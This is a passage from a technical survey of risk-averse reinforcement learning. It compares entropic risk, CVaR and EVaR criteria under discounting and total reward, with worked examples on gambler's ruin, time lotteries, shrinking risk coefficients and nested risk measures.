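| 1 | 40 or 0 | 1 | 16.00 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 3 | 17.92 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
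| 3 | 40 or 10 | 5 | 8.19 | 4.65 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 20 | 7 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 9 | 6.04 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 11 | 3.01 | 2.96 | 0.18 |

An agent that maximises expected return chooses the second target whether 0.8 is a discount factor or a survival probability. With 0.8 as a discount factor, the ERM agent chooses the third target, because even the lower reward of 10 is worth 3.28 after discounting. With 0.8 as a survival probability, the agent receives nothing from the third target in 67% of runs, so the ERM of that target is at most −2 log(0.67) = 0.79, however large the reward. The ERM agent then prefers the first target, although that target gives zero reward half the time, because it can reach it before the episode is likely to end.

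### When the chance of ending is itself uncertain

A designer may not know the chance of termination. In continuous time, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) supposes that the episode ends at a constant rate, but that the agent knows only a gamma distribution for that rate. With parameters a and b, the probability that the episode lasts beyond time t is

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ.

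This probability can serve as a discount function, as γᵗ does when the termination rate is known. With a = 1 it is the hyperbolic discount function, which falls quickly at first and slowly later because an episode that has already lasted a long time probably has a low termination rate.

For expected return, the agent can still replace the uncertain ending with the matching discount function. For a risk-averse agent, this replacement now causes a larger error. With a = 2 and b = 10, the average duration is 10, so a penalty of 0.2 per unit of time totals 2 on average. A known rate of 0.1 would give the same average and a CVaR of −8.0 at α = 0.05. With the uncertain rate, the CVaR is −15.9. The ERM is minus infinity for every positive β, because the probability of a very long episode falls only as a power of its length, while the weight that exponential utility gives it grows exponentially with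 length.

Discounting is still correct when γ is a real preference about time. If the one-state process never ends and the agent can earn interest on money it has not yet spent, −2 is the correct value and there is no risk for discounting to hide.

### Total reward with an explicit ending

The direct remedy is to model termination explicitly and stop discounting. The designer adds a final state with no further rewards, gives every step a chance of leading there, and lets the agent apply its risk measure to the undiscounted sum of rewards (the total-reward criterion). The chance of termination can then differ between states and actions, which a single discount factor does not allow.

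Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik require the process to be transient, which means that the expected number of visits to each state other than the final one is finite under every stationary policy (one that always acts the same way in the same state). A process in which an agent can cycle through states forever is not transient. A designer can make any discounted process transient by replacing the discount factor γ with a probability 1 − γ of ending at each step, but this conversion preserves only the expected return, as the one-state process shows.

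For ERM, the total-reward criterion has a simple recursion. Let w(s) be the lowest expected value of exp(−β × remaining reward) that the agent can achieve from state s. An action that gives a reward r multiplies this quantity by exp(−βr), so

w(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ p(s'|s, a) exp(−βr) w(s'),

where p(s'|s, a) is the probability of moving to s', and w = 1 in the final state. The agent doesn't need to remember the reward it has already collected, and since the equation is the same at every step, it doesn't need a clock either. With discounting, by contrast, the risk coefficient that applies to the remaining return shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, and the best action in a state can change with time.

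The one-state process is transient, but its ERM is minus infinity once β reaches about 0.527, so transience does not guarantee a finite ERM. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that if the best attainable ERM is finite, a stationary policy attains it. Their result allows both positive and negative rewards, while earlier results on this problem needed stronger conditions.

The result also holds for EVaR, which is the largest value of ERM + (log λ)/β over all positive β. An agent can maximise EVaR by finding the best policy for each β and then choosing the β that gives the highest value. For that β, the second term is the same for every policy, so the stationary policy that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for EVaR.

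*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives EVaR a more intuitive meaning, as the lowest mean return under any probability distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one (a measure of how far the two differ) is at most −log λ. In the one-state process at λ = 0.05, this limit is about 3.0, and under the worst distribution within it the episode continues with probability 0.982 instead of 0.9. Episodes then last 55 steps on average, so the EVaR is −11.0. EVaR is more cautious than CVaR at the same level, but it remains finite for every λ above 0 because it can always use a β small enough for the ERM to be finite.

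Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik compare the kinds of policy that different criteria require. A Markov policy can depend on the state and the time step, and a history-dependent policy can also depend on earlier events, such as the reward collected so far.

| Criterion | Optimal policy with discounting | Optimal policy for total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Stationary | Stationary |
| ERM | Markov | Stationary |
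| EVaR | Markov | Stationary |
| Nested CVaR | Stationary | Stationary |
| CVaR of the return | History-dependent | History-dependent |
| Value-at-risk of the return | History-dependent | History-dependent |

Removing the discount therefore simplifies the problem for ERM and EVaR but not for static CVaR. The coin game with a middle choice had no discounting, but its best CVaR policy still required memory of the toss result.

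Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik propose three ways to compute the optimal policy: a linear program and versions of value iteration and policy iteration, which improve an estimate step by step. All three need the transition probabilities. Su, Hau and colleagues remove this requirement in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. The method relies on ERM being elicitable, meaning that it minimises the average of a suitable loss, so an agent can learn it from samples. They report quick and reliable convergence on small problems in which the agent can store a separate value for every state and action.

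### Gambler's ruin

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik also apply the total-reward criterion to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler repeatedly decides how much capital to bet and may quit at any time. The game has a natural end but no natural discount factor. In one version, each bet wins with probability 0.68, and the game stops when the gambler quits, goes broke or reaches a capital of 7. The only reward comes at the end and equals the gambler's capital, or −1 if the gambler goes broke.

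A gambler who maximises expected reward keeps betting one unit at a time. Starting with a capital of 1, the gambler reaches 7 with probability 0.532 and has an expected reward of 3.26, compared with 1 for quitting.

Under ERM, a bet of 1 that cannot bankrupt the gambler multiplies the expected value of exp(−β × capital) by

0.68 exp(−β) + 0.32 exp(β).

The gambler wants this quantity to be low, and the factor is below 1 only if exp(β) is less than 0.68/0.32 = 2.125, which means β is below 0.754. Gamblers with a higher β quit immediately, whatever their capital. A gambler with β between about 0.345 and 0.754 bets with a capital of 2 to 6 but quits at 1, where another loss would mean ruin. If β is below about 0.345, the gambler also bets at 1. In each case the rule depends only on current capital, not on earlier bets.

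The corresponding choice under EVaR depends on how much the odds could worsen. A gambler who starts with 1 and keeps playing goes broke with probability 0.468. Playing is better than quitting as long as this probability stays below 0.75, since 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 × 1 = 1. Raising it from 0.468 to 0.75 takes a divergence of 0.165, or about −log 0.85, so the gambler plays if λ is above about 0.85 and quits if it is lower.

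### Gambles over dates

Discounting also determines how an agent treats uncertainty about when it will receive a reward. Economists call a gamble over the date of a fixed payment a time lottery. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 arrives at either step 1 or step 19 with equal probability. Its expected discounted value is (0.9 + 0.135)/2 = 0.518. If the reward always arrives at step 10, the average date, its discounted value is 0.349. An agent that maximises expected return therefore chooses the uncertain date. This happens because γᵗ is convex in t, so arriving nine steps early raises the discounted value by more than arriving nine steps late lowers it.

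Under CVaR at α = 0.5, only the later date counts, so the time lottery is worth 0.135 and the agent chooses the sure date. It switches back to the lottery once α exceeds about 0.69. Under ERM, the choice also depends on the size of the payment. At β = 0.2, a payment of 10 is worth 3.84 under the lottery and 3.49 on the sure date, so the agent chooses the lottery. For a payment of 20, the values are 5.94 and 6.97, so it chooses the sure date.

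These reversals disappear if γ is a chance of survival. The agent then receives the payment with probability 0.518 under the uncertain date and 0.349 under the sure one. Each option pays either 1 or 0, so no criterion that favours better odds can prefer the sure date. The CVaR at α = 0.5 is also higher for the uncertain date, at 0.035 against 0. An agent that uses CVaR with discounting therefore avoids uncertain dates for a reason that is absent from the problem the discount factor was supposed to represent.

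A penalty for each step changes the agent's attitude to uncertain dates again. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on arrival and −0.05 for every step it takes, without discounting, both options have an expected total of 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them. CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.5 for the sure date and 0.05 for the uncertain one, so any aversion to uncertain dates comes only from the risk measure.

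### What people choose

DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, tested whether people like uncertainty about when they will receive a prize as much as expected discounted utility implies. This theory, the standard model in economics, values a lottery by the average of γᵗu(x), where u(x) is the utility of receiving x. The curvature of u makes no difference to time lotteries, because the prize is the same at every date.

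In the experiment described in their working paper, *Time Lotteries*, 197 participants answered five questions. Each question asked them to choose between two distributions of payment dates with the same mean, for the same prize. The first offered $15 either in two weeks, or in one week with probability 0.75 and five weeks with probability 0.25. At the end, the experimenters selected one question at random from the session and paid according to the answer.

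In the group with delays of up to 12 weeks, 65.7% chose the sure date in the first question, and only 2.9% chose the more uncertain dates in all five. In the group with delays of up to 5 weeks, the figures were 56.0% and 9.9%. Expected discounted utility predicts the opposite difference between the groups, since longer delays should make uncertain dates more attractive. People who were more averse to ordinary gambles over money also tended to avoid uncertain dates.

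Hyperbolic discounting does not explain these choices either, because the hyperbolic function is also convex. DeJarnette and colleagues instead model a person who maximises the average of φ(γᵗu(x)), where φ is a second function applied to the discounted utility. They prove that this person avoids every uncertain date if and only if φ is more concave than the logarithm. The logarithm is the threshold because log(γᵗu(x)) = t log γ + log u(x) is linear in t, so only the average date matters. With u(x) = x, exponential utility of the discounted payment is more concave than the logarithm only where β times the discounted payment exceeds 1, which is why the ERM agent's attitude to uncertain dates changes with the size of the payment.

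However, aversion to uncertain dates can conflict with stochastic impatience, which DeJarnette and colleagues define as a preference for pairing the larger of two prizes with the earlier date. For example, one coin toss might give either 20 now or 10 at step 10, and another either 10 now or 20 at step 10. A stochastically impatient agent prefers the first, which has the higher expected discounted value with γ = 0.9, at 11.74 against 8.49. But the first coin toss has a lower worst outcome, at 3.49 against 6.97, so an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 prefers the second. An ERM agent at β = 0.2 also prefers the second, which it values at 8.26 against 6.77 for the first.

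DeJarnette and colleagues prove that this conflict arises in a broad class of models, which covers many forms of discounting and of non-expected utility. In these models, an agent that even once chooses a sure date over an uncertain one with the same mean must violate stochastic impatience. A modeller can give up stochastic impatience, or can relax the independence axiom across periods while keeping it for gambles within a period.

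### Replies and alternatives

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) points out that preferences can be stationary without favouring uncertain dates. Stationary here means that adding the same delay to both options leaves the choice unchanged. The rules it studies convert an uncertain date into an equivalent sure date, in such a way that independent delays add up. One family of such rules gives the equivalent date as

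(1/k) log E[exp(kT)],

where T is the uncertain date. Expected discounting corresponds to k = log γ, which is negative. At γ = 0.9, it treats the lottery over steps 1 and 19 like a sure payment at step 6.25. Reversing the sign of k gives step 13.75, later than the average of 10, so a person with this rule avoids the uncertainty.

A person who averages the two rules dislikes a small chance of a long delay but likes a small chance of an early payment. In the question about $15, with weeks as steps, the equivalent date is 2.01 weeks, later than the mean of 2, so the person prefers the sure date. If the payment instead comes in five weeks with probability 0.75 and in one week with probability 0.25, the equivalent date is 3.99 weeks, earlier than the mean of 4, so the person prefers the lottery.

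*Monotone additive statistics* cites the experiment as support for such mixed attitudes. It reports that 2.9% of participants always favoured uncertain dates and 12.4% always avoided them, which leaves 84.7% who did neither. Those figures match the long-delay group. In the other group, 9.9% always favoured uncertain dates and 3.3% always avoided them, so mixed choices were about as common.

*Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) replaces discounting with growth rates. When an agent faces the same lottery repeatedly, judging options by long-run growth can remove its preference between fixed and uncertain payment times. If a new round starts after every payment, a payment that takes 1 or 19 steps with equal probability arrives once every 10 steps on average, as does one that always takes 10.

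Models that separate attitudes to time and risk can still conflict with stochastic impatience. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, prove that, in a broad class of models, stochastic impatience holds if and only if risk aversion is close enough to the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. This elasticity measures how willing a person is to shift consumption between periods. They find that two widely used models, by Epstein and Zin and by Hansen and Sargent, violate stochastic impatience at the parameters that economists commonly choose.

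## How does the discount factor change risk aversion over time?

Under ERM, discounting makes an agent less cautious about gambles that pay out later. An agent with risk coefficient β judges a gamble at step t as if its coefficient were βγᵗ, so it eventually behaves like an agent that maximises expected return. An agent that maximises CVaR ranks a single delayed gamble as it would an immediate one. But if its earlier rewards are uncertain, it too may value a small late gamble at close to its mean.

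### A coefficient that shrinks

Write ERM(X; β) for the entropic risk measure of X with coefficient β. A reward X at step t contributes γᵗX to the return, and

ERM(γᵗX; β) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βγᵗX)]
= γᵗ × [−1/(βγᵗ)] log E[exp(−βγᵗX)]
= γᵗ ERM(X; βγᵗ).

*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) calls this property positive quasi-homogeneity. The factor γᵗ in front scales every option at step t equally, so discounting affects the choice between them only through the coefficient inside, βγᵗ. At step 100 this coefficient is 0.90β for γ = 0.999, 0.37β for γ = 0.99 and about 0.00003β for γ = 0.9.

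Discounting makes the agent less risk-averse over time because it shrinks the stakes, and exponential utility is almost linear over small stakes. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 can choose between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. At step 0, it values the gamble at 1.37 and takes the sure 4. At step 18 with γ = 0.9, discounting reduces the choice to a sure 0.60 or an even chance of 0 or 1.50, and the agent gambles.

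The table gives the gamble's certainty equivalent in the units of the step at which it pays. The agent gambles when this exceeds 4.

| Step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 1.51 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 2.97 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.97 |

The agent is indifferent when its coefficient, βγᵗ, is about 0.0822, and it gambles once the coefficient falls below that. With β = 0.5, it gambles from step 18 at γ = 0.9, step 180 at γ = 0.99 and step 1,805 at γ = 0.999. A higher β delays the change only a little. At γ = 0.9, an agent with β = 5 starts with ten times the coefficient but gambles from step 39, 21 steps later.

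If the designer divides payments delayed to step t by γᵗ, the discounted stakes are the same as at step 0, so an ERM agent is equally cautious and makes the same choices. Delaying payments without this compensation changes its choices.

### Planning with a changing coefficient

Without discounting, an agent can compute the ERM of a long episode one step at a time, working backwards from the end. It relies on the tower property, which says that the ERM of a gamble equals the ERM of its conditional ERMs:

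ERM(X; β) = ERM(ERM(X | Y; β); β).

With discounting, the agent also has to take the factor γ outside the inner ERM, and this changes the inner coefficient from β to βγ. The best value attainable from state s at step t is then

vₜ(s) = maximum over actions a of ERM(r(s, a) + γvₜ₊₁(s'); βγᵗ).

Hau and colleagues prove that an agent choosing the maximising action at every step achieves the highest possible ERM of the whole return. The agent does not need to randomise its actions or remember past rewards, but it must know the current time step, which is unnecessary under the total-reward criterion. So an agent that sees only the state cannot in general follow the best policy, however much it trains.

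An equation equivalent to Hau and colleagues' exact recursion for ERM in discounted problems existed long before their paper, although they present theirs as the first. Bäuerle and Rieder describe two papers by Jaquette, from 1973 and 1976, on the exponential utility of the discounted reward over an infinite horizon, and a 1987 paper by Chung and Sobel that begins with the full distribution of the discounted reward and then turns to exponential utility. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, restate Chung and Sobel's recursion, which multiplies the coefficient by γ at each stage, and note that an optimal policy therefore need not be stationary. They add that in 1975 Porteus proposed a recursion with a fixed coefficient, which optimises a different criterion.

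A designer can include the current risk coefficient in the agent's state instead of the time step. *Risk-Sensitive Dividend Problems* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2013) does this for an insurance company that decides each period how much of its surplus to pay to shareholders before it is ruined. The state consists of the surplus and a coefficient that starts at β and is multiplied by the discount factor γ every period. A company that maximises expected discounted dividends can use a stationary band strategy, which pays nothing when the surplus is in certain ranges and pays it down to a fixed level in others. Under exponential utility, the best policy is still a band strategy, but the bands depend on the period.

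Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also study power utility functions, such as the square root. Under these, the best policy depends on the history as well as the time step, because past reward affects how cautious the agent is.

An ERM agent that ignores the time step can still do almost as well as the best policy. Suppose it chooses between the sure 4 and the gamble at every step forever, with independent gambles, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Always taking the sure 4 has an ERM of 40.0, and always gambling has an ERM of 26.4. The best policy takes the sure 4 up to step 17 and gambles from step 18, for an ERM of 40.8. That is only 2% better than always taking the sure 4, because late rewards are heavily discounted. The difference in undiscounted reward is much larger, since the best policy eventually averages 5 per step instead of 4.

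### Restarting the clock

The agent that plans at step 0 to gamble at step 30 will still gamble when it gets there if it uses the coefficient 0.5 × 0.9³⁰ = 0.021. But a planner that solves the problem again at every step, treating the present as step 0, will use a coefficient of 0.5 at step 30 and take the sure 4. The same can happen when a system resumes from a saved state and restarts its step count at zero.

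Someone could exploit this change in risk aversion. At step 0, the agent values the gamble at step 30 at 4.74, so it would agree to give up a sure 4 and pay 0.7 at step 30 in return for the gamble. If its clock restarts at step 30, it then values the gamble at only 1.37 and would sell it for 1.4, leaving it with 0.7 instead of the sure 4.

Restarting the clock does not change the choices of an agent that maximises expected return, because it multiplies the values of all the agent's options by the same number. For the ERM agent, the designer has to decide what β describes. If β describes caution about the whole discounted return as seen from the start, the clock must keep running. If it describes how the agent should treat any gamble it faces, the risk coefficient should not shrink with time.

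### Why the policy eventually stops changing

The coefficient βγᵗ approaches zero but never reaches it, yet the optimal policy doesn't have to keep changing forever if the process has finitely many states and actions. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that, for every β and every γ below 1, some optimal policy for such a process is ultimately stationary, meaning that it uses the same rule at every step after a certain point.

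Their proof starts with small coefficients. As in the proof of Blackwell optimality, the ranking of two stationary policies can change only finitely many times over a bounded range, here because each policy's ERM is an analytic function of the coefficient. Some stationary policy is therefore the best stationary policy for every coefficient between 0 and some β₀ > 0.

This policy also beats policies that change over time. Suppose that deviating from it once, at the first step, improved the result. The coefficient at the next step is smaller and so lies in the same interval, so deviating again would improve the result further. Deviating at every step would then give a stationary policy better than the best one, which is a contradiction. If β starts above β₀, the coefficient falls below β₀ after finitely many steps, and the agent can use the stationary policy from then on. In the choice with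 the sure 4, β₀ is the 0.0822 found above.

Earlier work had stated the theorem, but Bäuerle and colleagues could not reconstruct two inequalities in its proof and found that a third was false as written. They repaired the proof by choosing a smaller interval of coefficients.

The final policy maximises expected return. Bäuerle and colleagues show that, among policies with the same expected return, this policy has the lowest variance, and that higher moments settle any remaining ties. An agent choosing between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 therefore takes the sure 5 at every step, however late.

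The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many states. For example, a casino might have infinitely many tables, each offering a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 0 or 10. The sure amount differs between tables, and chance decides which table the agent visits. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the agent gambles from step 18 onward where the sure amount is 4, from step 40 where it is 4.9 and from step 83 where it is 4.999. If the sure amounts come arbitrarily close to 5, there is no step after which the agent's rule is fixed at every table.

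### A lottery that changes the best choice

Bäuerle and colleagues illustrate the change of policy with a repeated lottery. Each round takes two steps, and the prize is 7. The agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. With γ = 0.95, paying 1 has the highest expected discounted value, but an agent with β = 1 prefers to receive 1 in the first four rounds and pays 1 only from the fifth round on.

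This policy has an ERM of 22.8. Always paying gives 21.4, always receiving 1 gives 15.6 and always taking the free lottery gives 15.5, so no fixed choice does as well.

At γ = 0.99, the same agent waits for 20 rounds before it starts to pay, and the wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1. So for any fixed γ below 1, the agent eventually pays for the better odds, but as γ approaches 1, its first decision settles on receiving 1. That is also the best choice under a risk-sensitive criterion for the long-run average reward. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that the first decision has this link to the average criterion whenever the process satisfies certain mixing conditions, which require the influence of its starting state to fade. In the lottery, the first decision for γ near 1 matches the eventual decision at a fixed γ only for β up to about 0.67.

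The threshold β₀ can also be very sensitive to γ. In another of their examples, the agent chooses once between two lotteries, and the riskier one's expected discounted value is higher by (γ − ½)². Near γ = 0.5, this advantage is tiny, so the agent takes the riskier lottery only if it is almost risk-neutral. At γ = 0.51, the threshold is about 0.00125. At γ = 0.5, the two expected values are equal, and the safer lottery is best for every coefficient up to 3.49.

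### Computing the policy

Hau and colleagues develop a practical method based on the vanishing coefficient. They first find the policy that maximises expected return, ignoring risk. They then choose a step T, assume the agent will follow this policy from T onwards, and work backwards from T to 0 with the coefficients βγᵗ.

They bound the loss in ERM from ignoring risk after step T by

βγ²ᵀD²/8,

where D is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, divided by 1 − γ. The bound comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which implies that the ERM of a quantity with range D is at most βD²/8 below its mean. One factor of γᵀ is there because the coefficient has shrunk by step T, and the other because the agent discounts whatever it loses after that. If the agent instead followed an arbitrary policy after T, the loss would shrink only like γᵀ, and the planner would have to look at least twice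 as far ahead for the same accuracy.

With β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 10, the bound is 625 × 0.9²ᵀ, so planning 53 steps ahead guarantees a loss below 0.01. The bound can be much larger than the actual loss. In the endless choice between the sure 4 and the gamble, switching to the risk-neutral policy at step 10 loses 1.04, while the bound is 76, and switching at step 18 loses nothing.

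The same method solves EVaR problems if the agent repeats it for a grid of coefficients and keeps the best policy. Hau and colleagues need a grid because the function they maximise can have several peaks, so a search that only moves uphill could stop at one that isn't the highest. In their experiments, they usually had to solve between 20 and 50 ERM problems.

They tested the method on five standard problems with a horizon of 100 steps and estimated each policy's risk from 100,000 simulated episodes. One comparison method used the same grid but kept the coefficient fixed over time. The table gives each policy's EVaR at λ = 0.1, where higher is better.

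| Problem | Shrinking coefficient | Fixed coefficient | Risk-neutral policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −6.73 | −10.00 | −6.53 |
| Gambler's ruin | 5.34 | 4.17 | 2.29 |
| Inventory, first version | 67.4 | 64.6 | 40.6 |
| Inventory, second version | 189 | 188 | 186 |
| River swim | 303 | 217 | 300 |

The fixed coefficient did worse than the shrinking one on all five problems. On machine replacement and river swim, it also did worse than ignoring risk, probably because it made the agent too cautious about late rewards that hardly affect the discounted return. The risk-neutral policy did slightly better than the new method on machine replacement, which can happen because the method only guarantees a policy within a chosen tolerance of the optimum.

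### Multiplying rewards by 1 − γ

Some designers multiply all rewards by 1 − γ, so that the return stays on the scale of a single reward whatever the discount factor. The quasi-homogeneity formula shows what this does to an ERM agent:

ERM((1 − γ)G; β) = (1 − γ) ERM(G; β(1 − γ)).

The agent behaves as if its coefficient on the original return were β(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, this is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.0822, so the agent takes the gamble at step 0 instead of step 18. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would make its initial coefficient ten times smaller. To undo the effect, the designer has to divide β by 1 − γ.

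The scaling also ties β and γ together, which makes them hard to tune by hand. For a gamble at step t, the coefficient is now β(1 − γ)γᵗ, which is largest at γ = t/(t + 1). At step 10, it rises from 0.021β at γ = 0.8 to 0.035β at γ = 0.9, then falls to 0.009β at γ = 0.99. An experimenter who increases γ and holds β fixed would therefore change the agent's risk aversion as well as its patience, and the risk aversion could rise or fall.

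### CVaR and a single delayed gamble

CVaR is positively homogeneous, so CVaR(γᵗX) = γᵗCVaR(X). If nothing else in the episode is random, the delay scales the value of every option by the same factor and doesn't change the agent's choice. At α = 0.5, the even chance of 0 or 10 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the sure 4 at every step. At α = 0.9, the gamble's CVaR is 4.44, so the agent gambles at every step. Multiplying rewards by 1 − γ doesn't change these choices either.

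The result changes when earlier rewards are random. Let Y be the discounted return from earlier steps, and let X be a late reward that is independent of it. The CVaR of the total is the largest value, over all η, of

η − (1/α) E[max(η − Y − γᵗX, 0)].

When γᵗ is tiny, the best η is close to the α-quantile of Y. In nearly all runs where Y is below that quantile, the total stays below it whatever the value of X, so each unit of γᵗX reduces the shortfall by one unit. These runs have probability α, which cancels the factor 1/α, so the late reward adds γᵗ times the average of X over those runs. This average is E[X] because X is independent of Y. The late reward also shifts the best η slightly, but the shift has no first-order effect because the original η already maximises the objective.

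The agent is cautious only because of the few runs in which Y is so close to the edge that X decides which side the total falls on. If Y has a smooth distribution with density f at the edge, a second-order expansion gives

CVaR(Y + γᵗX) ≈ CVaR(Y) + γᵗ[E[X] − γᵗ(f/α)Var(X)/2].

Under ERM, the corresponding term in brackets is E[X] − γᵗβVar(X)/2. For small late gambles, the CVaR agent therefore behaves like an ERM agent with β = f/α. A wider spread of earlier rewards lowers the density f at the edge, which makes the CVaR agent less cautious about later rewards.

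Suppose the agent first receives a reward spread evenly between 0 and 20 and, before receiving it, must decide whether to take the gamble or the sure 4 later. The density is 0.05, so f/α is 0.1 at α = 0.5. The approximation is exact here, and the agent values the gamble at 5 − 1.25γᵗ. The table compares this with the other cases at γ = 0.9.

| Step | ERM, β = 0.5 | CVaR, gamble alone | CVaR, after the random reward |
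|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0 | 4.56 |
| 18 | 4.08 | 0 | 4.81 |
| 30 | 4.74 | 0 | 4.95 |

The agent that refused the gamble at every delay now accepts it from step 3. The earlier reward would not change the ERM column, because ERM is additive for independent risks.

Both independence and a smooth distribution matter. If the late gamble tends to lose in runs that are already bad, the agent values it at its mean within those runs, which is lower than its overall mean. If the earlier reward is a coin toss between 0 and 10, the agent's caution may never fade. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of runs are those in which both the toss and the late gamble gave 0, so the agent values the gamble at 0 and takes the sure 4, even at step 1,000.

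EVaR behaves similarly. It is positively homogeneous, so a single delayed gamble keeps its rank. Hau and colleagues show that scaling a gamble by γᵗ raises the coefficient that defines its EVaR by a factor of 1/γᵗ, which cancels the discount. In a longer episode, however, the same coefficient β has to apply to the whole return, so the agent's risk aversion again falls over time as βγᵗ.

### Measuring the distance to a target

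So far the CVaR agent has had to decide in advance, but it can do better if its choice depends on its earlier rewards, as in the coin game with a middle choice. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to find the best such policy. For a fixed η, maximising the formula above means minimising the expected amount by which the return falls short of η. The agent therefore treats η as a target and tracks how far ahead or behind it is with the stock that Ávila Pires and colleagues use, a number z that starts at −η and becomes (r + z)/γ after each reward r.

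The division by γ keeps z in the units of the current step. If G₁ is the return from step 1 onwards, measured in the units of step 1, then

r₀ + γG₁ + z = γ[G₁ + (r₀ + z)/γ].

The shortfall of the whole episode is thus γ times the shortfall of the rest of the episode, starting from the new value of z. The agent faces the same kind of problem at every step, so it can use one fixed rule that depends on the state and z. With γ = 0.9 and a target of 10, z starts at −10. After a reward of 3, z becomes −7/0.9 = −7.78, because the agent now needs 7.78 at step 1 to reach the target. If the agent then receives no reward, z falls to −8.64.

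When the agent chooses between the sure 4 and the gamble, with nothing to follow, its choice depends on z. If z is below −8, the agent gambles because it is so far behind the target that the gamble's higher mean matters more than the chance of getting nothing. If z is between −8 and 0, it takes the sure 4. If z is 0 or more, it has already reached the target and neither option can make it fall short, so the criterion rates them equally.

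This rule stays the same, but it makes the agent cautious less often at later steps. The range from −8 to 0 at step t is only 8γᵗ wide in the original units. When the first reward is spread evenly between 0 and 20, the agent takes the sure 4 to avoid risk in 36% of runs if the choice comes at step 1, 14% at step 10 and 1.7% at step 30.

Muni and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards lie between −m and m, the agent can treat any z beyond ±m/(1 − γ) as if it were at that limit, because no later rewards can move the return across the target. With m = 10 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 100. A gap of 5 in discounted return, measured from the start, equals 5/0.9²⁹, or about 106, in the units of step 29. That is past the limit, so if the gap is still 5 at that step, an agent that is behind the target maximises expected return for the rest of the episode, and one that is ahead can take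 any action.

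## What changes when risk is assessed at every step?

An agent with a nested criterion applies its risk measure at every step, to the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Potential-based shaping still doesn't change the agent's optimal policy, even if episodes start in different states. However, the agent's attitude to a gamble depends on when it learns the result and, under CVaR, on how many steps the gamble is spread over, neither of which matters under a static criterion.

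### Shaping inside the recursion

For a risk measure ρ, the nested value of a state s is

V(s) = maximum over actions a of ρ(r(s, a, s') + γV(s')),

where s' is the random next state and the final state has a value of 0. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, characterise the measures that suit this recursion, which they adapt from the recursive utilities of economics. They prove that some optimal policy for an endless process is stationary, so the agent needs neither a clock nor a record of past rewards.

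Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. Suppose that it has already lowered the value of every next state by that state's potential. The quantity inside the risk measure is then

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] = r + γV(s') − Φ(s).

In state s, Φ(s) is a known constant. If the risk measure ρ is translation-invariant, this constant can be taken outside it, so the value of every action in s falls by Φ(s) and the agent's choice stays the same. For an episode that ends with a potential of zero, the argument applies to each state in turn, working backwards from the final state. For an endless process, suppose that γ is below 1, rewards and potentials are bounded, and ρ never falls when every outcome improves. The recursion then has only one bounded solution, which is V − Φ.

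The result covers a large family of measures. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, survey both nested and static criteria based on the optimized certainty equivalent, which is the largest value over all numbers η of

η + E[u(X − η)]

for a utility function u. Different choices of u give CVaR and ERM. Every measure in the family is translation-invariant, for the same reason as CVaR.

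Random start states could reverse the choice of an agent using static CVaR, but they are less of a problem when risk is assessed at every step. In the earlier example, the agent in state A chooses between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 12. At α = 0.5, the nested values of these options are 5 and 0, so the agent takes the sure 5 regardless of B's potential. If the agent also applies its risk measure to the random choice of start state, shaping may reorder the inferior policies, but a policy that is best from every start remains best overall.

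The shaping term has to be inside the risk measure because it depends on the next state. Averaging the term and adding it outside the measure can make a nested agent miss risk too, as in the earlier gamble between "win" and "lose".

### A coefficient that does not shrink

The recursion that Porteus proposed in 1975 is a nested version of exponential utility. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, write it in terms of Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s:

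Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/θ) log E[exp(−θ max Q(s', a'))],

where the maximum is over the next action a'. This is the same as applying ERM with coefficient β = θ/γ to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The coefficient is the same at every step, whereas under static ERM it shrinks as βγᵗ.

In 1995, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used a recursion of this kind for discounted control problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed shocks. The resulting decision rule stays the same over time, unlike the rule obtained by applying exponential utility to the whole discounted cost.

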